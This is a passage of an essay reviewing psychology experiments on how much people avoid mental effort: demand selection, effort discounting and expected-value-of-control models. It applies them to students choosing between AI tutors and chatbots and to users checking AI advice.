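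In *What matters in making demand-based decisions* (2021), Janczyk, Feghhi and Rosenbaum had people choose between doing arithmetic at a laptop and carrying a bucket down an alley. The arithmetic lasted 9, 18 or 27 seconds, and in the second experiment the problems contained two or four digits. People chose the bucket more often when the arithmetic would last longer, and when the problems had four digits, even if the time was the same. In the model that fitted the choices best, going from two digits to four had the same effect as adding 24 seconds of two-digit arithmetic.

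This experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for premise 2. First, people made about twice as many errors on the four-digit problems, so difficulty and errors went together. Errors can't have been the only consideration, though, since people made none with the bucket but still sometimes chose the arithmetic. Second, Janczyk and colleagues asked people to pick the easier task, so the choices reflect what people judged to be easier, which may differ from what they would have chosen without that instruction.

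Janczyk and colleagues suggest that people may choose tasks by how long they feel. If hard thinking makes a task feel longer, avoiding effort would be difficult to tell apart from avoiding felt time, even in principle. Fleming and colleagues' digit-sorting task, which separated effort from actual time and failure, remains better evidence that effort itself matters. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* offers some evidence from brain imaging. In its experiment, people were more likely to avoid a task later if it had strongly engaged a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in control. But slow and error-prone tasks may engage that region too.

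### Whether people have to notice the difference

In Kool and colleagues' first experiment, 12 people said they hadn't noticed that one deck switched colours more often, even after hearing about it. They still chose the low-demand deck 71% of the time. Kool and colleagues concluded that demand avoidance doesn't depend on awareness. But the group was small, and some of them could have felt that one deck was more tiresome without knowing why.

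Other researchers think it matters whether people notice the difference in demand, and Mækelæ and colleagues point to evidence that people who detect it avoid the harder option more. Strobel and colleagues estimated when each person detected the difference by finding the trial after which their choices became consistent. Most people chose consistently within about a dozen trials, but 16 to 22% took more than half of a 72-trial block and 2 to 4% never did. This method can't distinguish people who didn't notice from people who noticed and didn't care.

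Noticing may also explain the most surprising result from the online sample, that people with higher IQs avoided effort more (r = 0.21). Thinking should be less of a burden for them, and when Kool and colleagues measured how much switching slowed each of 19 people down, those it slowed more avoided it more (r = 0.54). The two findings are compatible if intelligent people find switching easier but also notice sooner which option involves less of it. Patzelt and colleagues acknowledge that differences between people in this task may partly reflect how they learn, but they didn't ask participants what they had noticed.

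Experiments that label the easier option are more relevant to AI tools than those that leave people to discover it, because people already know that a chatbot is easier than a Socratic tutor. Zhang and Leber (2024), in *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, had people search for a digit among red and blue squares. In the easy version, a cue named the colour to search. In the hard version, the cue was "large" or "small", so people first had to judge which colour had more squares. The choice screen identified each version, and people chose the easy one 87% of the time.

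People in that experiment were also slower and made more errors on the hard version. In a second experiment with 92 people, Zhang and Leber therefore showed the squares for a second before the digits appeared, which gave people time to compare the colours. Accuracy was then almost the same in both versions, and the time difference shrank from about 0.8 seconds to 0.2. People still chose the easy version 75% of the time. The labels may partly explain why these preferences were stronger than in the number task, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

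The second experiment also had eight people who chose the hard version more than 90% of the time. Kool and colleagues had found fewer such people when the options changed appearance and position from run to run, so they suspected that people who seem to seek effort are actually choosing a favourite colour or side of the screen. That explanation fits these eight poorly, since the options had labels and swapped sides halfway through. They may have preferred the harder task, like the challenge-seeking students in Randez and Hélie's study.

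### Whether demand avoidance is a stable trait

If the number task measured a lasting trait, a designer could use it to predict who will bypass a demanding AI tool. Strobel and colleagues tested 217 participants twice, five weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.61 between each person's choices in the two tests. Mækelæ and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 in a study of 39 people and called this poor reliability. Strobel and colleagues call the behaviour trait-like, estimating that about 59% of the variation in choices reflects stable differences between people. The correlations are similar, and the disagreement is mostly about what the measure is used for. Correlations of this size are high enough to show that people differ consistently, but a student's result would be a shaky basis for decisions about that student.

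It is less clear what the stable differences are. Strobel and colleagues also gave their participants questionnaires on need for cognition, self-control and related traits, and combined the scores into a measure of willingness to invest mental effort. This measure was essentially unrelated to demand avoidance, even after they allowed for measurement error and for when people seemed to detect the difference in demand. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, an earlier study of 50 people, had linked more self-control to less avoidance (r = 0.38), but Strobel and colleagues' larger study would probably have detected a relationship even half as strong.

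Mækelæ and colleagues compared three effort tasks and found a similar result. Need for cognition was weakly related to how well people reasoned (r = 0.18) and to how much money they would give up to avoid a demanding memory task (r = 0.17), but not significantly to their choices in the demand selection task (r = 0.09). So people who say they enjoy thinking don't seem to choose the harder number task much more often than others.

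Strobel and colleagues suggest that the task was built to push everyone toward the easy option, leaving little room for personality to affect choices. But their participants' choices covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, so personality had plenty of variation to explain. I find it more plausible that need for cognition concerns problems that people find interesting, and hardly anyone is interested in judging whether a number is odd. Zhang and Leber also found that avoiding the comparison of colours didn't predict whether people used an efficient strategy in a similar search task. But most of their participants avoided the comparison almost every time, which made a relationship difficult to detect.

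### A test with programming tasks

Laboratory tasks leave out most of what people consider when deciding how to do a piece of work. Lachman, Hadar and Hertz (2022), in *Cost–benefit considerations have limited effect on the decision to exert cognitive effort*, used a more realistic choice. They gave information systems students 15 short programming tasks, each requiring the same operation on between one and 15 lists of numbers. Students could either write the code for one list, then copy and adjust it for each of the others, or write a function, a reusable piece of code that works for any list. A function takes more thought at first but saves work later, so someone weighing the extra thought against the work saved should use functions more as the number of lists grows.

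In the first experiment, more than half of the students never wrote a function, even for 15 lists. They all knew how, because they had to write one to take part. Sixteen students wrote at least one, and they did respond to the effort and benefits involved. They used functions more often when there were more lists. They also used them more often later in the session, perhaps because they had grown tired of copying.

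The students who only copied may have been avoiding immediate effort, even though this meant more effort later. Lachman and colleagues suggest that they may not have thought beyond the initial effort, since planning is itself effortful. Alternatively, copying and pasting may have been so easy that they didn't care which method they used. An AI tutor's questions also require effort now for a benefit later, so students who consider only the initial effort would tend to reject the tutor even if it saved them work before the exam.

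In the second experiment, students only had to say whether they planned to use a function, knowing they would later code two of the tasks as planned. All 50 planned to use one at least once, and 24 planned to do so for every task with more than one list. These were third-year students who had taken courses in software design, so they may have had better habits than the first-years in the first experiment. But in the third experiment, 50 first-years planned each task just before coding it, and only 10 of them never wrote a function.

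Planning changed what students did without making them more sensitive to the effort and benefits of writing functions. Their use of functions jumped when a task had more than one list, but adding further lists made little difference. Lachman and colleagues think the students were following a rule taught in programming courses, which is to write a function for anything you do more than once. The planning question also mentioned functions, so it may have worked mainly as a reminder. Either way, a single question led many students to choose the option that takes more thought at the start.

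### From number tasks to AI tools

Choosing between two coloured patches resembles choosing an AI tool much less than programming does. The most obvious difference is how much effort people can save. Both options in the number task require an answer on every trial, and the easier one only requires less switching. A chatbot can do nearly all of a student's thinking, so students should avoid effort more strongly than people do in the laboratory.

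Unlike the choice between patches, which has no consequences, a student's choice of tool can affect a grade. Higher stakes give the student more reason to choose the tool that makes them think if they have to pass an exam without AI, but more reason to choose the chatbot if only tonight's homework counts and the chatbot is more accurate than they are.

People should usually avoid mental effort less when a task is meaningful to them. They may be happy to think about an essay on a subject they chose, so the number task is probably a poor guide to how they would approach it. The task may better predict what students do with a worksheet they consider pointless.

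Skill matters more with AI tools than in the number task, which is easy for almost everyone. In the online sample, people got 95% of answers right with the easy option and 93% with the hard one, so they risked little by choosing the hard one. But a tutor's question may be too hard for a student to answer. Differences in skill should therefore push weaker students toward AI that gives direct answers and make experts more willing to use a tool that questions them.

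Participants do not come to the laboratory with a habit of choosing a particular patch, but many students are used to opening a chatbot as soon as they get stuck. This habit should make them more likely to bypass a tool that requires thought, but a student who acts on it may not be weighing up effort at all. Habit would favour the answer-first tool for someone who has always written their own first drafts.

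Reputation also plays no part in the number task. Students may choose a tool that makes them think if a teacher or classmates can see what they use, just as the programmers seem to have followed a rule about good practice. This pressure is weaker in private. Concern about reputation can also discourage students from using a judgment-preserving tool if it shows a teacher their wrong first answers.

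People in the number task choose hundreds of times, but a student may choose an AI tool once and keep it all term. Someone who picks the easier task on 65% of trials still does the harder one on the rest. If the same mild preference leads a student to install the easier tool, the student may never use the harder one.

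## How much money people give up to avoid thinking

In the number task, people chose the easier option about 65% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how strong their preference was. Someone might give up a dollar to keep the easier option, or might switch for an extra penny. Researchers can measure the aversion by paying people for each option and finding how much extra it takes for them to choose the harder one. Psychologists use the term effort discounting for how much less a person values a reward because earning it takes effort.

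### From offers to a price

In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) devised a procedure, since adapted by others, for measuring how much money people give up to avoid mental effort. They tested 25 adults aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88 on the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. In the 1-back, the person compares each letter with the one just before it, while in the 4-back they have to remember the last four letters in order and update them every few seconds.

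Participants first practised every level, up to the 6-back for the younger adults and the 4-back for the older ones. Then they chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The 1-back offer started at $1, then went up if the person chose the harder level and down if they chose the 1-back. The first change was 50 cents, and each later change was half the one before. After six choices, the offer was near the person's indifference point, the amount at which the two options are equally attractive.

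Here is how the choices might go for an invented participant deciding about the 4-back:

| Choice | Offer for the 1-back | Offer for the 4-back | Participant picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 2 | $0.50 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 3 | $0.75 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 4 | $0.88 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 5 | $0.94 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 6 | $0.97 | $2.00 | 4-back |

The last choice raises the 1-back offer to $0.98, which is the indifference point. Dividing that by the $2 offered for the 4-back gives a subjective value of 0.49. This person would give up $1.02 to do the 1-back instead of the 4-back.

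The experimenters drew one of each participant's choices at random, and the participant repeated the chosen task four times for the amount offered. Payment depended on keeping up the effort, not on accuracy, so people who were bad at the 4-back would not lose money by choosing it. Every level took the same time, so nobody could finish sooner by choosing an easier one.

### What the price depends on

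The $2 was worth less to people at harder levels. For the 4-back, it was worth $0.98 on average to the younger adults, as in the example, and $0.40 to the older ones. The amounts they gave up were small, but the task was short. If each repetition was one run of 64 letters, it lasted about five minutes, so the younger adults were giving up around $12 an hour, more than the $10 an hour they earned for taking part.

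Accuracy fell as the levels got harder, so people might have been giving up money to avoid failure. When Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and speed, each extra level still lowered the value people put on the task by about 13% of the full reward for younger adults and 21% for older ones. Failure is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but adjusting for past accuracy doesn't capture how well people expect to do. In a later study with the same memory task, people who thought they had performed better also put a higher value on the effortful options (r = 0.23). The amount people give up therefore reflects their skill and confidence as well as their willingness to think. A student who avoids a tutor's questions because they expect to get them wrong may need easier questions more than a bigger reward.

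The same problem affects the comparison between age groups. Older adults were about as accurate on the 3-back as younger adults were on the 4-back, yet they valued the reward less. In a second experiment, however, adjusting for how much people said they cared about getting a high score reduced the age difference to borderline significance (p = 0.059). The meta-analysis *Aging and Economic Preferences* found no significant overall effect of age on willingness to make an effort, though a small number of studies gave some evidence of an effect for mental effort. In *Make it worth it*, adolescents chose between learning two words and learning four, and the value of effort was unrelated to age (r = −0.08).

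That second experiment, with 33 new participants, also varied the size of the reward. On average, a $1 reward for the 3-back was worth $0.60 to participants, a loss of 40 cents. A $5 reward for the same task was worth $3.07, rather than the $4.60 it would have been worth if they had given up a fixed amount to avoid the effort. They gave up nearly five times as much to avoid the same work, as if effort took away a share of the reward. That share was somewhat smaller for the larger reward, though the difference was significant only in the older group.

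Whether people give up a fixed amount or a share of the reward to avoid thinking matters for premise 3, which says that people weigh effort against what they would gain. If the amount is fixed, making an assignment count for more marks would eventually make the thinking worthwhile. If it is a share, a student who would accept a chatbot's answer worth 60% as much as their own might still accept it when the assignment counts for five times as many marks. Five dollars is too little to settle the question, so experiments with large incentives are a better guide.

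In Westbrook and colleagues' first experiment, people with a high need for cognition gave up less money to avoid thinking, as expected, but the trait accounted for only 10% of the differences between people. Mækelæ and colleagues found a weaker link, and some later studies have found none. Enjoyment of the task may be a better predictor. In an experiment with 40 people who considered typing words backwards for money, those who found the typing more fun put a higher value on rewards that required it (r = 0.39 to 0.43), while need for cognition made no significant difference.

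### People who would take the harder task for equal pay

The procedure never offers the harder task for less money than the easy one, so it cannot distinguish people who are indifferent between the tasks from people who find the 1-back dull and would accept less money to do the 2-back. Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, changed the procedure so that people could show a preference for harder levels. They asked 116 young adults to choose between every pair of levels from the 1-back to the 4-back, with each level paying one euro. Then they raised and lowered the pay for whichever level the person had preferred. Of the participants, 71 valued the 1-back most, 40 valued a harder level most, including 13 who valued the 4-back most, and five had no clear favourite.

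Only 34.5% said their main motive was to avoid effort. Another 22.4% wanted a challenge and 11.2% wanted to avoid boredom. Some gave their own reasons, such as not wanting to perform poorly while being paid. So a dislike of thinking may not be why someone gives up money for an easier task.

The sums on screen were hypothetical, since participants received the same compensation whatever they chose. They lost no money by saying they preferred hard tasks, so the group of 40 might have been smaller if choices had affected pay. On average, value still declined as load increased, most steeply between the 2-back and the 3-back.

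### Effort now and effort later

How much money people give up to avoid effort may also depend on when the effort is due. In *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, Johnson and Most (2022) had psychology students type 50 words backwards to learn what the task was like. The students then chose between $20 for typing a set number of words backwards and a smaller sum for doing nothing. Depending on the question, the typing and the money were both due now, in a day or in a month. The table shows what the $20 was worth to the 72 students in the analysis.

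| Words to type backwards | Now | In a day | In a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $15.39 | $15.86 | $16.04 |
| 50 | $11.19 | $13.15 | $13.03 |
| 75 | $9.97 | $11.44 | $11.94 |
| 100 | $7.63 | $9.04 | $10.17 |

A student with these average values would change their mind as the work came closer. Given a choice between $9 for doing nothing and $20 for typing 100 words next month, they would choose to type, because that offer is worth $10.17 to them. If the typing were today, they would take the $9. Most of the change in value came between today and tomorrow, and the difference between a one-day and a one-month delay was not significant.

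The effect was concentrated among students with a low need for cognition. For the lowest third, the average value of the reward rose from $8.45 when the work was due now to $11.17 when it was due in a month. For the highest third, it rose only slightly, from $12.64 to $13.03.

The study has several limitations. The students mostly imagined the effort, although they knew the experimenters might draw one of their choices and make it real. Typing more words also takes longer, so the students may have been putting a price on their time rather than on the effort. All of them answered the questions about now first and those about next month last, so any drift in their answers over the session would look like an effect of timing. The money was also delayed whenever the work was, so the results may partly reflect how people think about future money.

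Yang and Holroyd (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting*, dealt with the last two problems by asking about six due dates in random order and paying everyone a month later, whenever the work was due. In their first experiment, 40 people considered typing between 50 and 200 words backwards for £10. Delaying the work raised the reward's value only for 200 words. The second experiment offered £2 for the N-back, which keeps time and physical effort constant. Delay made no significant difference up to the 4-back, but for the 6-back the reward was worth about 18 pence more if the work was due in a week instead of now. In the third, 58 people without depression showed a similar pattern, starting at the 3-back. Among 50 people with marked symptoms of depression, rewards for effort were worth less overall, and delay did not make the hardest levels more attractive.

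Yang and Holroyd conclude that people prefer to put effort off only when the task is demanding enough. They suggest that their participants, who believed their choices would count, were unwilling to give up real money to postpone a fairly easy task. But the difficulty level at which delay began to matter differed between experiments, and samples of about 40 could have missed a small effect at the easier levels. In fact, nobody had to do the task they had chosen, and everyone received the amount at which they had been indifferent.

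It is also uncertain whether people were put off by having to make the effort soon. Participants had just finished practising, so they may have been tired and unwilling to start again at once. They may also have expected to have more free time later, though the experimenters tried to prevent this by allowing two days to complete any task. A student using an AI tutor late at night could also be tired. If tiredness is the cause, a break might bring the student back to the tutor. But if effort is always more off-putting when it is due now, a break would only postpone the problem.

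### Agreeing to a thinking requirement in advance

These results predict that people may endorse an AI tool's thinking requirement for next month but avoid it today. At the start of term, a student might sincerely choose a tutor that makes them answer first, then open a chatbot when the first problem set is due. The gap should be largest for demanding requirements, such as writing a full solution before seeing the AI's, and small or absent for light ones, such as giving a one-line reason. A few days' notice may be enough to produce the gap, since most of the change in the experiments came within the first few days of delay.

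No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction with an AI tool. Researchers have used effort discounting to put a monetary value on AI explanations, but they did not vary when people had to make the effort.

Surveys show that many students support such requirements in the abstract. Of the 330 students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3% wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer directly when they were stuck, and more than half wrote that it should never do so. But support depends on the question. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68% of students preferred direct help to indirect scaffolding, perhaps because direct help sounds less like cheating than being handed the answer.

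Students' accounts of their own behaviour fit the other half of the prediction. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), 12 of 13 programming students said they valued learning through effort but felt drawn to AI to reduce it. Five described using AI more than they thought they should. Students in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) had an AI teaching assistant with a button that revealed the solution. Some said deadlines tempted them to press it, and one asked the designers, "don't give us the option to be lazy."

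The closest thing to a test is *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026), a study of a Python course with 217 students. In week 2, Padiyath, Shen and Ericson had the students write their own rules for using AI, such as trying a problem for 30 to 40 minutes before asking for help. Nobody enforced the rules. Of the 185 students who completed the last reflection in week 11, 21 (11%) reported abandoning rules they valued when they were under pressure, for instance after starting an assignment too late.

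That is a small minority, but the students were reporting to their instructors, and some may not have wanted to admit it. There was also no comparison group. A deadline both brings effort closer and leaves less time, so a student who breaks the rule may be unable to finish otherwise. A better test would have students choose between an answer-first tutor and a chatbot for similar problem sets, some a week ahead and others just before starting, with equal time to do the work and no way to change the choice afterwards.

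If the prediction is right, letting students commit in advance would help, as Johnson and Most suggest for people who don't enjoy thinking. Padiyath and colleagues point out that sticking to a rule takes self-control at each of hundreds of decisions, while using AI freely takes none. If students can switch a mode off with a click, they face that decision each time, but a student who could lock a tutor's settings on Sunday would have to make it only once.

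Researchers also know little about how much friction people will tolerate before they abandon an AI tool. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) lists measuring this among students who use a tutor as future work. The price of the alternative does matter, since people in the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used AI more when requests for help cost less.

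Two registered experiments were designed to measure what people will pay to use AI. Sejas-Portillo (2025), in *A study on the willingness to substitute heuristics with ‘generative artificial intelligence’*, planned to let participants trade part of their reward for AI help with economic problems. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, expect people to pay more for AI when wrong answers carry a larger penalty. If they do, the payment will partly be for accuracy. To measure what people would pay just to avoid thinking, researchers would have to offer them an AI that is no more accurate than they are.

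## Weighing the cost of thinking against its gain when an AI gives advice

According to premise 3, people weigh the effort of thinking against what it would gain them. A user who does this should check an AI's answer carefully only when a mistake would have serious consequences or when the AI is often wrong. The most influential theory of this weighing comes from neuroscience. In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, estimates how much mental control to devote to a task. Researchers have since applied the same kind of calculation to AI advice, and this application doesn't depend on the claim about the brain.

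### The expected value of control

The expected value of control (EVC) is the expected benefit of applying a given amount of mental control, minus its cost:

EVC = (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome, added up) − cost of the control

Control has a target and an intensity. In a Stroop task, for example, a person can focus on the ink colour and concentrate on it more or less hard. The probability of each outcome, such as a correct answer or an error, depends on this control and on the current state, which includes the task's difficulty and the person's motivation. An outcome's value can be negative, as when an error costs money. It also includes any later rewards that the outcome makes possible, though these count for less than immediate ones. The last term is the cost of the control itself, which rises with intensity.

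In the theory, people choose the control with the highest expected value. They should therefore concentrate just hard enough to get what they want from a task, and harder if a correct answer brings a larger reward. A harder task may also call for more control, but at some point extra concentration stops improving the chance of success, and people should then give up.

In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) distinguish the reward for success from what they call efficacy, which is how much a person's effort affects whether they get the reward. A student may care a lot about an exam and still not study much if they think the grading is arbitrary.

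To test whether efficacy (how much a reward depends on performance) matters, Frömer and colleagues showed people a cue before each Stroop trial. The cue told them whether they could win $0.10 or $1.00, and whether winning would depend on a fast, correct response or on a weighted coin flip. The researchers adjusted the coin flip so that people could expect to win as much either way. People gave correct answers faster when the reward was larger and when their performance mattered. In the first study, with 21 people, the larger reward sped them up by about 10 milliseconds and higher efficacy by about 15. In the second, with 44 people, the figures were about 5 and 6.

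If people combine reward and efficacy as the theory predicts, a larger reward should matter most when effort can earn it. This effect was not significant in the first study (p = 0.116), but it was in the second (p = 0.009) and in a third with 35 people and four levels of each incentive (p = 0.027). Electrical activity at the scalp just before the Stroop word appeared showed the same effect, though it was barely significant (p = 0.046). Contrary to the researchers' predictions, pupil size didn't respond to reward and was smaller when efficacy was high.

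These effects are a few milliseconds in responses that took about two thirds of a second. They show people adjusting how hard they concentrate on a task they are doing anyway, which is very different from deciding whether to spend five minutes checking a chatbot's answer.

The efficacy of checking AI advice depends largely on whether the user can recognise an error. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the solution to a simple problem, but only 59.1% felt able to do so for a complex one. If a teacher makes a complex problem worth more marks, students who don't know how to check the answer have little extra reason to try.

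### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a correct answer is worth 10 to the user and a wrong one nothing. A user who checks the AI's answers corrects 60% of its errors and never overturns a right answer, but the effort subtracts 1 from the value they get.

| What the user does | Chance of a correct answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 90% | 0.90 × 10 = 9 |
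| Checks the answer | 90% + (60% of 10%) = 96% | 0.96 × 10 − 1 = 8.6 |

Checking gains 0.6 but takes effort valued at 1, so it is not worthwhile. It would be worthwhile if a correct answer were worth more than about 17, since 6% of 17 is just over 1. It would also be worthwhile if the AI were right only 70% of the time, because checking would then correct 18 answers in every hundred and gain 1.8.

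This user gets 8.6 from a judgment-preserving tool that forces them to check, and 9 from direct-answer AI. They should switch if doing so subtracts less than 0.4, whether in time, money or the risk of breaking a course's rules. They might also be able to fake the check. If they type a few words to get past the requirement, which subtracts 0.2, and find no errors, they end up with 8.8. That is better than checking honestly, and better than switching if switching subtracts more than 0.2. But if the user also learns something from checking, and values it at more than 0.4, they should stay and check properly.

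Users can also check more or less carefully, as the theory's idea of intensity suggests. Suppose a quick skim catches 40% of the errors and takes only 0.3 in effort. Skimming gains 0.4, so it is slightly better than accepting the answer unread. A careful check is best only when a correct answer is worth more than 35.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a general version of this calculation for workers. They point out that a worker who catches an error still has to redo the task, which takes effort and may not succeed. The net gain from checking in their model is:

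AI's error rate × chance of catching an error × (stakes × worker's chance of success − cost of redoing the task) − cost of checking

The stakes are the benefit of a correct result plus the loss from a wrong one. If the user in the example gets 75% of redone tasks right, and redoing one takes effort worth 2, checking gains only 0.1 × 0.6 × (10 × 0.75 − 2) = 0.33 before subtracting the effort of the check itself. But if wrong answers did harm worth 10, instead of being worthless, the stakes would double. The original check would then gain 1.2, enough to justify its effort.

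### Accepting an AI that is less accurate than oneself

Sometimes the user's alternative to accepting the AI's answer is to solve the problem themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for this choice. A person who maximizes their expected gain will accept the AI's answer whenever:

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

If the effort costs 1 and the stakes are 10, the last term is 0.1. The person should then accept the AI's answer even if they would be up to 10 percentage points more accurate on their own. This leads to some overreliance, even though the person has reasoned well and judged the AI correctly.

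A better AI can therefore lead to worse results. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75% of the time, the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and the stakes are 14. Handing over the task without checking loses 10% of 14, or 1.4, on average. A worker who is bad at checking will do the task themselves if the effort of doing it is equivalent to a loss of 1. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss from handing over the task falls to 0.7, so the same worker hands it over, and the employer gets a correct result 70% of the time instead of 75%.

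Huang and colleagues also apply their model to real data from a clinician's diagnoses. Working alone, the clinician agreed with experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's help, this fell to 15, but the clinician took about a third less time per case. The difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

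Economists have studied similar choices with models of rational inattention, in which people decide how much information to take in when attention takes effort. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice and can then put effort into investigating further. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting that effort. They prove that advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possibilities, such as a patient being ill or healthy. This generalizes a result by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt.

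AI advice can make decisions worse when there are three possibilities. In Chen and colleagues' example, 30% of patients would benefit slightly from a treatment (+1), 10% would benefit a lot (+3), and it would hurt the other 60% (−3). Treating everyone would lose 1.2 per patient on average, so a doctor without AI would find it worthwhile to run tests before deciding. AI advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip the tests, which saves effort but leads to worse decisions because the tests would have provided valuable information. As the advice becomes more informative, decision quality can fall before it rises.

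All these models assume premise 3, so they aren't evidence for it. But they show that a user who gets poor results from skipping a check isn't necessarily biased or careless.

### The maze studies

The most thorough test of premise 3 with AI advice is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), a set of five studies with 731 people. Participants saw mazes with four possible exits and had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, similar to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Participants practised with the AI and got feedback, but nobody told them how accurate it was. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

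In the first study, 340 people worked on easy, medium or hard mazes, with grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit. The others also saw its route highlighted and could check the answer by following it, because wrong routes always went through a wall. Without the route, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. The route made no difference in easy mazes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted, because people could already solve those easily. In hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

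Two of their predictions failed. They expected the route to reduce overreliance in medium mazes too, but it didn't. They also expected the route's effect in hard mazes to depend on people's need for cognition, but found no sign of this. They suggest that the medium mazes may not have been hard enough for the route to save much effort, while the hard ones may have been too hard even for people who like to think. This is possible, but they proposed it only after seeing the results. An unplanned analysis did find a link with need for cognition in the medium mazes.

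In the second study, 170 new participants got the AI's route in words ("left, up, right, up") instead of highlighting. They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted route, in both medium and hard mazes. The written route was no better than having no explanation. Explanations seem to help only if they make checking easier.

The third study used hard mazes and displays meant to make the AI's errors obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted route stopped at a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue after crossing one. Overreliance in the blue group was 0%, but each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the group had roughly 45 chances to accept one. The blue line was also close to an explicit statement that the AI was wrong. The result suggests that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but it is weak evidence about how they weigh effort.

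The fourth study varied the reward. Each of 114 participants did some hard mazes for $0.01 per correct answer and others for $0.50, and they accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when the bonus was larger. Half of the participants saw the highlighted route, which again reduced overreliance. In the statistical model, the larger bonus had an effect of 0.93 and the route an effect of 2.47, so making the answer easier to check seems to have reduced overreliance more than a bonus 50 times as large.

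The fifth study used an adapted effort-discounting procedure in which 76 people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. In the medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so these differences came to less than two cents per maze.

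The fourth study is the best evidence for premise 3, because only the money changed. A larger maze takes more effort but also more time, and participants in the first study earned a flat $4 however long they took. They were also more likely to fail at a larger maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues had removed any medium or hard maze that all six pretesters solved, so some people who accepted a wrong exit may have tried to find the right one and got lost.

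Checking may be harder to improve outside mazes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Reviewers sometimes changed their minds about what would count as correct, whereas a maze route that goes through a wall is plainly wrong.

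### Paying people to solve problems themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus could offset the effort of thinking. They gave 180 people five minutes each to identify objects in 30 distorted images. For each image, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. Besides taking effort, solving an image left less time for the others.

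One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had solved the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving images on which the AI was not confident.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
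| Accepted it where the AI does better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted it where people do better than the AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Even without a bonus, people were more than three times as likely to accept the AI's answer on images where the AI did better than people. They could go by the AI's confidence and by how distorted each image looked. Acceptance also fell sharply when solving paid extra. Both results fit premise 3.

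As in the worked example, the bonus also encouraged people to pretend to solve images. In the group with a bonus on every image, people chose to solve the image but submitted the AI's answer in 45% of responses, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of them probably reached the same answer independently, but others said they had chosen to solve images only to collect the money.

The differences in overall accuracy are less convincing. They are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 would normally be far too small to detect a difference of that size. Holstein and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but these may result from how they weighted the data. Accuracy improved most clearly on images where people do better than the AI, rising from 50% without a bonus to 57% when the bonus applied only to images on which the AI was unsure.

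Whether an incentive is framed as a reward or a penalty may matter as well as its size. In the worked example, it makes no difference whether a correct answer earns 10 or a wrong one loses 10, because the gap between them is the same. But according to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, recent studies have found that people respond faster when rewarded for good performance, and more slowly and accurately when penalized for bad performance. Penalizing errors might therefore be a better way to get users to check AI answers than rewarding correct answers.

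### Whether people really weigh costs and gains

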